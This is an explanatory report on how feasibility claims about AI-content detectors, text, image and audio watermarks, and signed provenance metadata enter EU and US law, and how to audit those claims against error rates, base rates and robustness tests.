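# Overstated technical feasibility in AI regulation and how to audit such claims

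## What is a feasibility claim, and how does one enter a law?

A feasibility claim is a statement that a technique can, or cannot, do a specified task under specified conditions. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on such claims. For example, a duty to put hidden marks in AI-generated images makes sense only if the marks survive ordinary use, and an exemption for text makes sense only if nobody can mark text reliably. Companies, campaigners, researchers and officials all make feasibility claims to lawmakers. The techniques in dispute include watermarks (hidden patterns that a system places in content as it generates it), AI-content detectors (software that judges whether content is AI-generated without relying on a mark), the scanning of private messages, and machine unlearning (changing a trained model so that chosen training data or knowledge no longer affects it).

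Workado, an Arizona company, sold a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but it scored 53% on everyday prose in tests by people outside the company. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, traces both numbers to the same developers in its complaint *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025). Students in Norway had built the underlying model to recognise AI-written research abstracts, and it classified 98.3% of academic items correctly. On non-academic text, the kind Workado's customers submitted, it caught 53.2% of the AI-written items. The two figures are not directly comparable because the higher one counts both human and AI-written items. On that broader measure, the model's best result for non-academic text was 74.5%. The FTC blurred the two measures when it announced the case by calling 53% an "accuracy rate".

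### The parts of a claim

A complete feasibility claim has seven parts: the task, the content or population, the threat model (who may try to defeat the technique, and with what skill, access and money), the error rates, the scale, the cost and the date. An invented claim with all seven might read: "In December 2026, a detector flags 90% of undergraduate essays that a chatbot wrote in full and 2% of essays that students wrote alone. These rates hold across 50,000 essays a year, at ten cents an essay, if the students do nothing to disguise the text." Shortening this to "detectors are 90% accurate" can turn a true laboratory result into a false premise for a law, and the kind of error depends on which parts are left out.

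An AI detector's error rate depends on whether its task is to spot text that a machine wrote in full or to spot any use of AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, which label a text as AI, human or mixed. It ran both on university application essays submitted before the release of ChatGPT, which people had therefore almost certainly written. Very few were labeled "AI", but Pangram flagged far more of them when the researchers counted "mixed" as a sign of AI use. Legislators often want the harder task, spotting any use of AI. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 American and European bills and laws on marking AI content and found 17 that cover content if AI had any part in making or altering it.

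A change of population can reduce accuracy even more. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested widely downloaded detectors on Kazakh text, because a Kazakh institution without its own tool would have no other option. One detector flagged 81.4% of human-written passages and generally scored human text as more machine-like than machine text. Another flagged 25.5% of human passages but 87.6% of 50-word human excerpts. The description of the content should therefore include its length as well as its language.

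Bills tend to omit the threat model, meaning the specific edits and attacks a watermark must survive. Of the 43 documents that Fábrega and colleagues studied, ten mention robustness, or how well a mark survives ordinary editing and deliberate attack, all in general terms. One image watermark may survive cropping but not compression, while another does the reverse. A developer told only that the mark must be hard to remove can't tell which to choose. The same paper gives an extreme example of an omitted tradeoff, in which the most robust visible watermark possible would cover the whole picture and so destroy it.

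Even a small error rate produces many errors when a system is used often enough. In 2021 the US Congress ordered a rule that would require technology to detect drunk drivers in all new passenger cars. Americans make an estimated 227 billion car trips a year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which has to write the rule, warned Congress in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) that even 99.9% accuracy could mean millions to tens of millions of wrong decisions annually, with sober drivers stopped or drunk ones let through. One error in every thousand trips would actually come to 227 million a year, more than the agency's figure.

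Claims that a technology works, or that it doesn't, can also become outdated. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. Schnell (2026) recounts the experiment in *Who Wrote This?* and cautions that it concerns the detectors of that year. The low error rates on admissions essays come from newer products and a different group of writers, so they don't refute the 2023 result, but they make it unsafe to cite that result as a fact about detectors in general.

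### Error rates and base rates

A test that sorts items into two groups can go wrong in two ways, so it needs two numbers. The detection rate is the share of target items that the test correctly flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent or human-made items that it wrongly flags. Both describe the test's behaviour when the truth is already known. A teacher or a court has the reverse problem: a flag has appeared, and the question is how likely it is to be right. That depends on a third number, the base rate, which is the share of all tested items that are in fact targets. Write *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate. Then:

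share of flags that are correct = (*d* × *b*) ÷ (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The top line counts the correct flags, and the bottom line adds the false ones.

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays with a detector that has a 90% detection rate and a 2% false positive rate. If a chatbot wrote 100 of the essays, the detector flags 90 of those and 18 of the 900 that students wrote, so about 83% of the 108 flags are correct. If a chatbot wrote only ten, the same detector flags nine of those and about 20 of the 990 that students wrote. Only about 31% of the flags are then correct, and more than two-thirds of the accused students are innocent.

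Overall accuracy, the figure sellers like to quote, hides this. When 100 of the 1,000 essays are AI-written, the detector classifies 972 correctly. When only ten are, it classifies about 979 correctly, so its accuracy rises slightly even though most of its flags are now wrong. A program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate in that second group. For 95% of flags to be correct when 1% of essays are AI-written, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.05%, or one human-written essay in 2,000. Schnell makes the same point with an imaginary detector that is right 95% of the time on both AI-written and human-written essays. About 16% of its flags are correct when 1% of essays are AI-written, and 95% are correct when half are.

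The two error rates also trade off against each other. Most detectors produce a score, and whoever runs one picks the score at which it raises a flag. A stricter threshold flags fewer human writers but misses more machine text. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* tested detectors that needed no training on labelled examples. Set to flag about 1% of human writing, they flagged 0.6% to 1.4% of new human texts but missed much of the machine text. The public detectors in the same study wrongly flagged far more human writing. By the study's calculation, 93% of one detector's flags and 97% of another's would fall on honest writers. A legislator cannot judge how a rule would affect people from one error rate alone, or from both without a plausible base rate.

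### Three senses of "feasible" and two errors

People use the word "feasible" in three senses. A technique may be possible in principle, meaning that nothing in mathematics or physics rules it out. It may have worked in a test. Or it may be workable in deployment, at the scale and cost the law implies and against people who have a reason to defeat it.

An argument from principle can show that error-free detection of machine-written text is implausible, but it doesn't rule out useful detection. Schnell imagines a perfect detector that knows exactly how likely a person and a machine each are to produce any given text. If both sources are equally common, the lowest average error any detector can reach is ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources are, from 0 when they produce identical writing to 1 when no text could come from both. Error-free detection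 therefore requires a TV of 1, meaning that no person could write anything a machine might write, which is hardly credible for ordinary prose. Useful detection requires much less separation, since a TV of 0.98 lowers the unavoidable error to 1%.

Drunk-driving technology shows that a device can be in testing without being ready for deployment. Several state highway safety offices run test vehicles with breath sensors, and two reviews that NHTSA published in 2024 describe some promising technologies. Neither review found a product on sale that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively (without any action by the driver), as the statute requires. In February 2026 no production car had such a product. A campaigner may call the technology feasible while a manufacturer calls it infeasible, and both may be describing the same sensor correctly, because "feasible" can refer to either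 testing or deployment.

This ambiguity leads to two errors. The first is to conclude that a technique will work in deployment because it passed a test or is possible in principle. A law based on this error may require what nobody can deliver, or penalise people whom the technique wrongly flags. The second is to claim impossibility where a technique works or soon could, usually by treating the failure of today's products as a limit in principle. This error can deprive the public of a protection it could have had.

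"Can" and "cannot" claims need different evidence. One good test under the stated conditions is enough to show that a technique can do a task. A "cannot" claim covers every technique, including those nobody has tried, so a series of failed products does not prove it. An argument from principle can prove it, but only for the exact task the argument addresses. Fábrega and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a chatbot to output a single vowel. There are five possible answers, and an answer that short has no room for a watermark. A duty to watermark every output is therefore impossible to meet if a court reads it literally, but this argument does not show that a 2,000-word article cannot be watermarked.

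### The routes into law

A feasibility claim can enter a statute in at least six ways.

- An outright duty requires the technique without conditions, which treats the claim as settled. Ohio's bill S 217 would have required a "distinctive watermark" on any content that a provider's models produce.
- A feasibility qualifier requires something only as far as it is technically feasible, and leaves others to decide how far that is.
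- A trigger clause holds back a duty or a power until someone certifies that the technique is ready.
- A technology-forcing standard demands more than existing technology can do and sets a deadline for reaching it, as Congress did with drunk-driving detection.
- An exemption leaves out content or services that lawmakers believe the technique cannot handle.
- A delay keeps the duty and moves its starting date.

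One statute can combine several of these. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 (SB 942) has both a qualifier and an exemption. Before members voted on it, a June 2024 staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), described watermarking as "in its infancy". It said that common screenshot and editing tools remove marks fairly easily, and that a user can give a genuine photograph a false mark by running it through an AI system. It also said that how to watermark text was "far less clear" than for images and video. An earlier version of the bill had covered text, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The enacted wording, recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), limits the disclosure duties to images, video and audio. It also calls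 for visible labels that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible".

Such a qualifier protects companies from a duty they cannot meet, but it postpones the question of what is feasible. Fábrega and colleagues found six bills that require marks to be as robust as is technically feasible. They object that this standard changes whenever the technology does. They also object that the most robust feasible mark is rarely one anybody wants, because robustness competes with other qualities, such as how good the picture looks.

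Technology-forcing laws differ in that they do not assume the technique already works. Consumer Reports (2024), an American consumer organisation, urged NHTSA to move ahead on drunk-driving detection, arguing that technology need not be fully developed when a standard is issued because the standard itself can attract investment. On this view, present failure is no objection, and the claim to check is a forecast that developers can reach the standard by the deadline. Congress allowed for a wrong forecast. It gave the government three years from November 2021 to issue the rule, permitted an extension of up to three more, and required a yearly report on the reasons for any failure to issue it. In 2026, NHTSA said it knew of no technology that was even claimed to come close to 99.9% accuracy.

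A delay may rest on a claim about something other than the technique. In July 2026 the European Union postponed parts of its AI Act. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cite delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national bodies to assess compliance. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) reports that the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the deadline for high-risk safety components of other products from August 2027 to August 2028. The duty to mark synthetic content moved much less. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, providers with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Raposo objects that Brussels has only given itself more time. The new dates are fixed, so the high-risk duties will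 begin then whether or not anyone has shown that companies can comply.

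## How do watermarks and provenance metadata work, and what do tests show?

Providers can mark AI-generated content in two main ways. A watermark is embedded in the content itself, through its word choice, pixels or sound. Provenance metadata is a signed record of origin attached to the file. The two fail in different circumstances, so a law that treats them as interchangeable may require one method to do something that only the other can do.

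### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a random draw picks the next one. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", after which "overcast" and "grey" are both likely and readers hardly care which appears. The watermark uses a secret key and the few words just before to generate the random number that settles such low-stakes choices. The result still looks random to a reader, but anyone who holds the key can check whether the choices match it more often than they would by chance.

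The "green list" scheme is the easiest version to calculate with. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, set it out in three steps, which the program repeats for every token:

1. It feeds the preceding token into a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same input.
2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, for example half and half.
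3. It raises the probability of every green token a little and then makes the draw.

The detector does not need the model. It rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. A person who knows nothing about the lists will pick a green token about half the time, while a marked model will do so more often. The detector expresses the surplus as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above what chance predicts:

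z = (*G* − *γT*) ÷ √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

Here *G* is the number of green tokens, *T* the total number of tokens and *γ* the green share of the vocabulary.

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A text with 130 green tokens has a z-score of about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text exceeds about three times in 100,000, so the detector flags this text. If someone then rewrites one unbroken half, the untouched half still has about 65 green tokens and the new half has about 50. The total falls to 115 and the z-score to about 2.1, so the detector misses the text. A threshold low enough to catch it would also flag nearly 2% of human writing.

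Scattered changes weaken the watermark more than changes in one block, because each token also determines the lists for the next one. If someone replaces a random half of the tokens, only about a quarter of the positions keep both their original token and its original predecessor, and z drops to about 1.1. Longer texts can withstand more editing. At the same 65% green share, a text of about 720 tokens would still exceed the threshold after someone replaced half of it in one block.

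Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on about 500 news passages of 200 tokens each and detected 98.4% of them. Most of the misses were passages that the model had memorised from human text. When the next word is almost fixed, as "Obama" is after "Barack", there is no free choice of word to carry the mark. Anthropic lists similar weaknesses in its own watermark: short passages, factual statements, code, and human text that the model has only proofread. Many bills cover content if AI had any part in making it, but the watermark may miss light AI editing, and a detected mark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

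Designers also have to choose how many preceding tokens to use in the hash. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains that a shorter window survives editing better, because changing one token alters fewer of the green lists that follow. But with a window of one token, the detector always classifies a given pair of tokens the same way. Human-written text that keeps repeating a "green" pair can then be wrongly flagged as watermarked, unless the detector counts each pair only once.

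### SynthID-Text and its live test

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text replaces the green list with a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with three rounds, though the researchers generally used 30 in their experiments. The model draws eight candidates for the next token from its normal probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. The key and the last four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate in each round. Candidates meet in random pairs, the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. The candidate left after three rounds becomes the next token. To detect the mark, the software recomputes the scores for a whole text and averages them. The average tends to be higher in marked text.

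The green list changes the model's probabilities, whereas the tournament selects among words the model has already drawn. If each match has exactly two candidates, every word keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible random seeds. More candidates per match strengthen the watermark but somewhat reduce the quality of the text.

To test whether watermarking affects quality, Google sent a random fraction of queries to its Gemini chatbot to a watermarked model and the same number to an unwatermarked one, then compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on grammar,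 relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. On a smaller Google model, watermarking with a 30-round tournament added 0.57% to the time needed to generate each token.

These results are strong evidence that a provider can watermark text at scale without users noticing, but they do not show whether the mark survives after a user copies and edits the text. Dathathri and colleagues also warn that larger and more advanced models tend to have fewer likely choices for the next word, which makes their text harder to watermark. Detection rates may therefore be lower for the most capable models than those measured on small ones.

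### How well text marks survive editing

*SAMark* (2026) compared text watermarks on two language models and two collections of text, with each detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text. Another AI model then paraphrased the marked passages lightly or heavily, or translated them into another language and back. The ranges below cover all four combinations of model and collection.

| Scheme | Unedited | Paraphrased | Heavily paraphrased | Translated and back |
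|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 99–100% | 24–44% | 10–25% | 13–53% |
| Green list | 100% | 56–78% | 27–46% | 54–67% |
| SAMark | 94–99% | 78–93% | 73–90% | 82–88% |

The green list survived better than SynthID-Text, but an AI judge ranked green-list text below unmarked text in all four settings and SynthID text above it. SAMark, the researchers' own scheme, marks the meaning of whole sentences instead of single words. The model drafts up to 64 candidates for each sentence and tends to keep one whose meaning fits a secret pattern, so a paraphrase that preserves the meaning largely preserves the mark. SAMark generates about 47 tokens for every token it keeps and takes more than five times as long per token as SynthID-Text. The researchers ran the comparison themselves and used open-source versions of the rival schemes, not Google's live system. Still, the results count against any general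 claim that text watermarks cannot survive paraphrasing.

SynthID-Text did much worse in a second test, reported in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026). Paraphrasing erased the mark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had first found it. The detector also wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked texts, including a standard typing-test sentence. However, it had found the mark in only 20% of the marked texts before anyone edited them, compared with 99% or more in the SAMark comparison. A gap that large on unedited text must come from the set-up, so the loss of 58 out of 59 is a poor guide to SynthID-Text in general. The same paper cites a 2025 test in which detection fell to 49.8% after paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation. In all three tests, a paraphrase by another AI model defeated SynthID-Text at least half the time.

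Each provider's watermark has its own key, so a checker has to test for each one separately, and the false alarms add up. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, suggests a central verifier that would pass a text to every participating provider's detector. If 20 detectors each had a false positive rate of 1% and their errors were independent, about 18% of human texts would be flagged by at least one detector. A rule that relies on such a verifier would have to limit this combined rate, which would require a much stricter threshold for each provider.

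### Images, audio and video

Images offer more room for a hidden mark than text does. Google's SynthID-Image watermarks finished pictures using two neural networks. An encoder changes the pixels too slightly for people to see, and a decoder looks for the change. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off among how well the mark survives editing, how invisible it is and how much information it carries.

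To measure robustness, the Google researchers marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 common changes, such as compression, noise and colour filters, at random strengths. With the false positive rate at 0.1%, they detected 99.98% of the marks, and 99.72% with every change at its harshest level. Seven rival watermarks averaged between 66% and 91% at random strengths. Their results were also very uneven. StegaStamp, for example, survived every kind of added noise but only about 25% of spatial changes, and human raters found more visible flaws in its images than in any other's. A bill that mentions robustness only in general terms would not exclude a watermark with these weaknesses.

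Google was testing its own product, in a version it offers to partners, and the 30 changes represent everyday use rather than deliberate attacks. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. They also expect detectors eventually to check most content shared on the web. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, detectors would wrongly flag a million of every billion unmarked images. By August 2026, both Google and OpenAI were putting SynthID marks in the images their models generate, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026).

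Google DeepMind also uses SynthID for audio and video, embedding the pattern in the sound or the frames. Gowal and colleagues argue that their conclusions carry over to other media, though they describe research on video and audio watermarks as sparse. They name partly marked content as one problem that still needs work. An example would be ten generated seconds in an otherwise genuine recording.

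### Signed provenance metadata

The leading standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and Google. Fritz (2026) explains how it works in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, another study for the Commission. The software that creates an image computes a hash of it, a short code that changes if the image does. It combines the hash with a statement such as "generated by model X at time Z" and signs the result with the provider's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that the image hasn't changed since. Forging the signature without the private key is practically infeasible.

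The record is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the content, not in it. If a user crops the image in a program that doesn't support C2PA and saves it again, the signature either no longer matches or disappears. Many platforms also strip metadata from uploads to protect privacy or save space, and the record often exceeds 10 kilobytes. A pixel watermark can survive the same upload because it is part of the picture. Plain text has nowhere to hold a signed record. A missing record proves little about whether a photograph is genuine, since most genuine photographs don't have one.

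A valid signature shows only that a certain party made a statement about the file and that the file is unchanged. The standard does not require anyone to check whether the statement is true. Fritz adds that the specification accepts signatures from expired and even revoked certificates. Accepting them undermines the guarantee that a court or an election authority would want from signed records.

### Why robustness and resistance to forgery conflict

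A watermark that survives editing will remain in text that someone has altered maliciously. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that in a 1,000-token text from a strict version of their scheme, which uses only green tokens, an attacker who knows the lists could change 200 tokens in the way that most weakens the watermark, and z would still be about 6.3. This makes the watermark hard to remove, which they present as a strength, but it also means that a person could rewrite a fifth of a harmless answer to include a libel or a dangerous instruction, and the detector would still attribute the result to the provider.

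A signature, by contrast, breaks when anyone changes the file. This stops people from altering the content while keeping the provider's endorsement, but it also makes the endorsement easy to remove. Puccetti finds the same pattern across techniques for marking text. Existing methods come close to meeting each of the EU AI Act's requirements separately, but no single method meets them all.

Using both a watermark and a signed record helps but doesn't remove the conflict. If the two match, a reader has good evidence of where the text came from and that nobody has changed it. Someone can still delete the record and alter the text, leaving a watermark that points to the provider and nothing to show the alteration. A regulator could reduce the harm by treating a watermark alone as evidence only that a provider's system was involved, and requiring a valid signature before holding the provider responsible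 for the exact content. A false positive can cause the same harm without a forger, as the typing-test sentence shows.

### The impossibility theorem

The best-known "cannot" claim about watermarks is a mathematical theorem. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish strong from weak watermarks. A strong watermark is one that no attacker with limited computing power can remove without significantly reducing the quality of the output. A weak watermark only has to resist a specified set of changes. The theorem concerns strong watermarks and rests on two assumptions about the attacker:

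- The attacker can judge whether a candidate output answers the original prompt as well as the marked one does.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of them can lead from any good output to any other.

If both hold, then for any watermark with a low false positive rate there is an efficient attack that turns a marked output into an unmarked one of at least equal quality. The attacker needs neither the secret key nor any knowledge of the scheme, and can use models weaker than the one that produced the text. In the basic version of the theorem, the attack succeeds with a probability of about (1 − *f*) ÷ 2, where *f* is the false positive rate. Under stronger conditions, the probability approaches 1 − *f*. With a false positive rate of 1%, these probabilities are about 50% and 99%.

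A detector with a low false positive rate rarely flags unmarked work, so marked outputs can make up only a small share of the good answers to a prompt. Under the second assumption, the attacker can reach the rest. The assumption fails when a prompt has only one correct answer, but that answer can't be watermarked either.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three text watermarks and two image watermarks. The average z-score for the green-list scheme fell from 6.2 to 1.6, while GPT-4, as judge, only slightly preferred the original text. They expect attackers to gain an advantage as models improve, because better models are better judges of quality. Their argument depends on the premise that checking an output is easier than producing one, which they consider plausible but do not prove.

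Where the two assumptions hold, the theorem rules out a watermark that defeats every determined attacker, so providers can't be expected to meet a legal duty to apply an unremovable one. It does not rule out weak watermarks, which Zhang and colleagues consider useful against careless or low-effort misuse. Google's image watermark, for example, was detected almost perfectly after a stated list of edits. The theorem also doesn't establish how many resources an attack takes in practice, and Zhang and colleagues describe their own attack as not very efficient.

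The theorem also counts an attack as successful if the attacker ends up with a different essay that would earn the same grade. Someone who needs to keep particular wording, or one exact picture of a public figure, faces a narrower task. The theorem doesn't cover forgery or signed metadata. It also doesn't address whether watermarks can survive compression and cropping, so an industry witness who cited it against a requirement that they do so would be misapplying it.

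### Open-weight models

Users of open-weight models can avoid some watermarks without having to attack them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that define the trained model, so anyone can download and run it. SynthID-Text and the green list change only how a program draws the next token, not the weights, so a user who runs the model on their own computer can switch the marking step off or use software that never had it. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing watermarks is difficult when models are used in this decentralised way. Puccetti lists nine widely used chat systems, and by October 2025 the developers of six of them had released open weights.

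Watermarks in hosted models also depend on the drawing step. Anthropic warns that several of its older Claude models may not reliably carry the text watermark when a customer changes the settings that control how random the draw is. Because the provider still runs the model, it can restrict those settings or repair the watermark, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can do neither on copies people have already downloaded.

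Developers can instead build the mark into the weights. Stable Signature, one of the two image watermarks that Zhang and colleagues attacked, does this by retraining the last part of an image generator so that every picture it produces contains the mark. Users then have no separate marking step to switch off, but anyone who holds the weights can retrain them to remove the mark. Gowal and colleagues say that open models need more work on security against attackers who can see inside the system. Until that work succeeds, a marking duty can work reliably for companies that run models for their customers but not for people who run open-weight models themselves, and the absence of a mark cannot show that a person made the content.

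## How did claims about watermarking shape European and American law?

Watermarking became government policy in 2023, the year when, according to Puccetti, most research on marking AI-written text began. In July, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to develop watermarks or provenance systems for AI-generated audio and visual content. They did not promise to mark text and, as Fritz notes, did not agree on a single method. Thierry Breton, then the European commissioner for the internal market, went further and claimed that watermarking would identify AI-generated content, including text.

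An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 made a similar claim. It defined watermarking as embedding information "which is typically difficult to remove" in AI outputs, including text (quoted in Fábrega et al.). That description fits the best image watermarks under ordinary editing, but not text watermarks, which paraphrasing often erases. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

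European lawmakers had access to better information. Fábrega and colleagues describe two European Parliament briefings from 2023, before the AI Act was adopted. One warned that paraphrasing could remove an invisible text watermark. The other warned that people could remove or alter watermarks, or make human-written text look AI-generated.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The technical solutions they use must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Interoperable means, roughly, that people can check content without a separate tool for each company. Feasibility depends on the type of content,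 the cost and the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

The feasibility qualifier appears only in the second sentence, where it limits how good the marks must be. The first sentence, read literally, requires a mark on every output, even a one-letter answer too short to hold one. The European Commission, which helps providers apply the Act, later dealt with this problem in a code of practice.

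The article also exempts AI that only assists with standard editing. Puccetti points out that the Act does not define assistive use. Correcting an essay's grammar probably qualifies and writing the essay does not, but he knows of no technique that directly tests for the difference.

### California's demand for permanent marks

In September 2024, California enacted SB 942, which covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers must put a hidden ("latent") disclosure in the content, give users the option of a visible ("manifest") one, and offer a free detection tool. As enacted, the law required disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible. The penalty is $5,000 per violation.

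Fábrega and colleagues see a conflict between the durability of the hidden disclosure and the information it must contain. Invisible watermarks may not have room for all the required details, which include the model and the time of creation. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (Serra, Araz and colleagues, 2026) describes two audio watermarks that carry 32 and 128 bits, enough for about four and sixteen characters of plain text. Such a watermark could hold a reference number for a fuller record in a database, but someone would have to run the database. Signed metadata has plenty of room, but anyone can strip it from the file. The law does not specify whether a provider should give up durability or detail if it cannot achieve both.

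### What 49 policy documents left out

To compare such wording with what the technology can do, Fábrega and colleagues searched legislative trackers and official websites for terms such as "watermark", "provenance" and "deepfakes". They found 49 documents from January 2022 to 3 January 2025. Of these, 43 were bills or laws: 32 from 18 US states, ten from the US Congress, and the AI Act. The other six were policy documents, such as agency guidance. Two researchers labelled passages by theme. They developed the themes on 31 documents, then labelled the rest independently. Their agreement score was 0.86, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

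Of the 43 bills and laws, 26 require people who use AI to disclose it, often in election advertising. Fourteen require providers to mark everything their systems produce. Among the bills that require an invisible mark, only SB 942 and another Californian bill, which failed, mention how anyone would detect it. In principle, a company could comply with the other bills that require one by adding a mark that nobody can find.

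Seven bills prohibit people from removing watermarks. Compressing a picture or tidying the spaces in a document can remove a watermark by accident, and researchers have to remove watermarks to test them. Only Ohio's bill limits the offence to people who intend to conceal that AI made the content.

By the researchers' count, robustness is the only technical performance property that any of the 43 documents mentions. None discusses how often a detector may wrongly flag human work, or whether someone could forge a mark, although the AI Act's word "reliable" arguably covers both.

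These counts show what the texts leave open, which may not reflect misunderstanding by their drafters. Ten documents require or encourage the development of standards, so some drafters may have left out technical details deliberately. The sample is also mostly failed bills, as only seven of the 43 became law and most of the rest lapsed when a legislative session ended. Still, Fábrega and colleagues found that most of the six policy documents, including the two European Parliament briefings, discuss technical limits in far more detail than the bills do, so people in government knew about these limits but seldom wrote them into legal text.

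### The Commission's three studies

The Commission obtained its own detailed evidence after the AI Act was law. On 8 May 2026 it published three expert studies that it had procured to inform the code of practice (European Commission, *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content*, 2026). This was almost 23 months after the Act's adoption and 12 weeks before the marking duty would begin. The experts could therefore influence how providers complied, but not whether the law required marks or which types of content it covered.

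All three studies conclude that no single technique meets every requirement of Article 50(2). They differ on how close each type of content comes.

Fritz, who finished his study in October 2025, considers signed metadata the most reliable evidence for images and video, and watermarks "moderately robust". He recommends using both, because anyone trying to hide an image's origin must then remove two different marks. He finds the main gap in standards, since each company has its own watermark and detector. Some of his evidence on robustness comes from Google's claims about its own SynthID watermark, so this part of his assessment is less independent than it looks.

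Puccetti finished his study of methods for text in January 2026. He judges that watermarks in a text of about 200 words remain detectable until someone changes a moderate share of the words. He rates logging best against editing. With this method, the provider keeps a record of everything its system writes and compares a suspect text with that record. He concludes that current techniques are effective, robust and reliable apart from a few weaknesses, which is generous given that every method in the study fails at least one requirement.

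For audio, Serra and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed more than a dozen specialists and ran a public questionnaire. They find that companies could use signed metadata immediately, but that watermarks, which survive most common changes to a recording, need shared standards before wide use. They also cite a 2025 test in which all the available watermarks were vulnerable to playing the audio through a loudspeaker and recording it again, although listeners would still hear the same content.

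### How the code of practice turned findings into rules

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, completed in June 2026, is voluntary. Providers who sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 50(2), but following it is not conclusive proof. Its main technical rules respond to problems that the three studies describe.

| Problem | Rule for providers who sign |
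|---|---|
| No single mark meets all four requirements | Two layers: signed metadata and an invisible watermark |
| Plain text cannot carry metadata | A watermark alone is enough |
| Very short text has little room for a watermark | No watermark required below 200 tokens |
| Detectors that do not rely on marks are not mature enough | Optional, and providers may limit the results to verified experts |
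| Watermark detectors lack common standards | Some form of interoperability by 2 February 2027 |
| No recognised benchmarks exist | Providers may rely on their own documented tests, which authorities can review |

A chatbot's reply on a screen needs only a watermark, but text inside a PDF, a Word document or a web file also needs metadata, because those files can carry it.

The threshold of 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, solves the problem of the one-letter answer. It is more cautious than Puccetti's study, which found only limited problems with texts longer than 30 to 50 words. According to the code, current techniques can mark a 200-token text with "at least a basic level of reliability", but the code gives no error rate for "basic". It also says the threshold should fall as methods improve.

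The robustness rules are more specific than anything in the bills that Fábrega and colleagues studied. Marks must withstand a list of ordinary changes, including compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. Providers must also test their marks against deliberate removal and copying. But the list includes playing audio aloud and re-recording it, and every audio watermark in the test cited by Serra and colleagues was vulnerable to that. Paraphrasing is a similar problem for text. The code requires robustness only "to the extent technically feasible", so a provider whose mark fails one of these tests may still comply. Someone who reads only the list could easily believe that marks survive everything on it.

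The code makes logging only an optional supplement, citing privacy, security, cost and the difficulty of running it at scale, although Puccetti rated it the best method against editing. The choice is defensible because a complete record of a chatbot's answers would reveal a great deal about its users, but it means that text relies mainly on the less durable method.

Providers must generally offer free detection tools to anyone likely to see the content. However, they may restrict the detector for watermarks in plain text to verified users with a legitimate need, such as journalists, researchers and regulators, because its results may mislead others. The code describes this restriction as temporary, but while it lasts, a provider can comply with a transparency duty by using a watermark that most readers cannot check.

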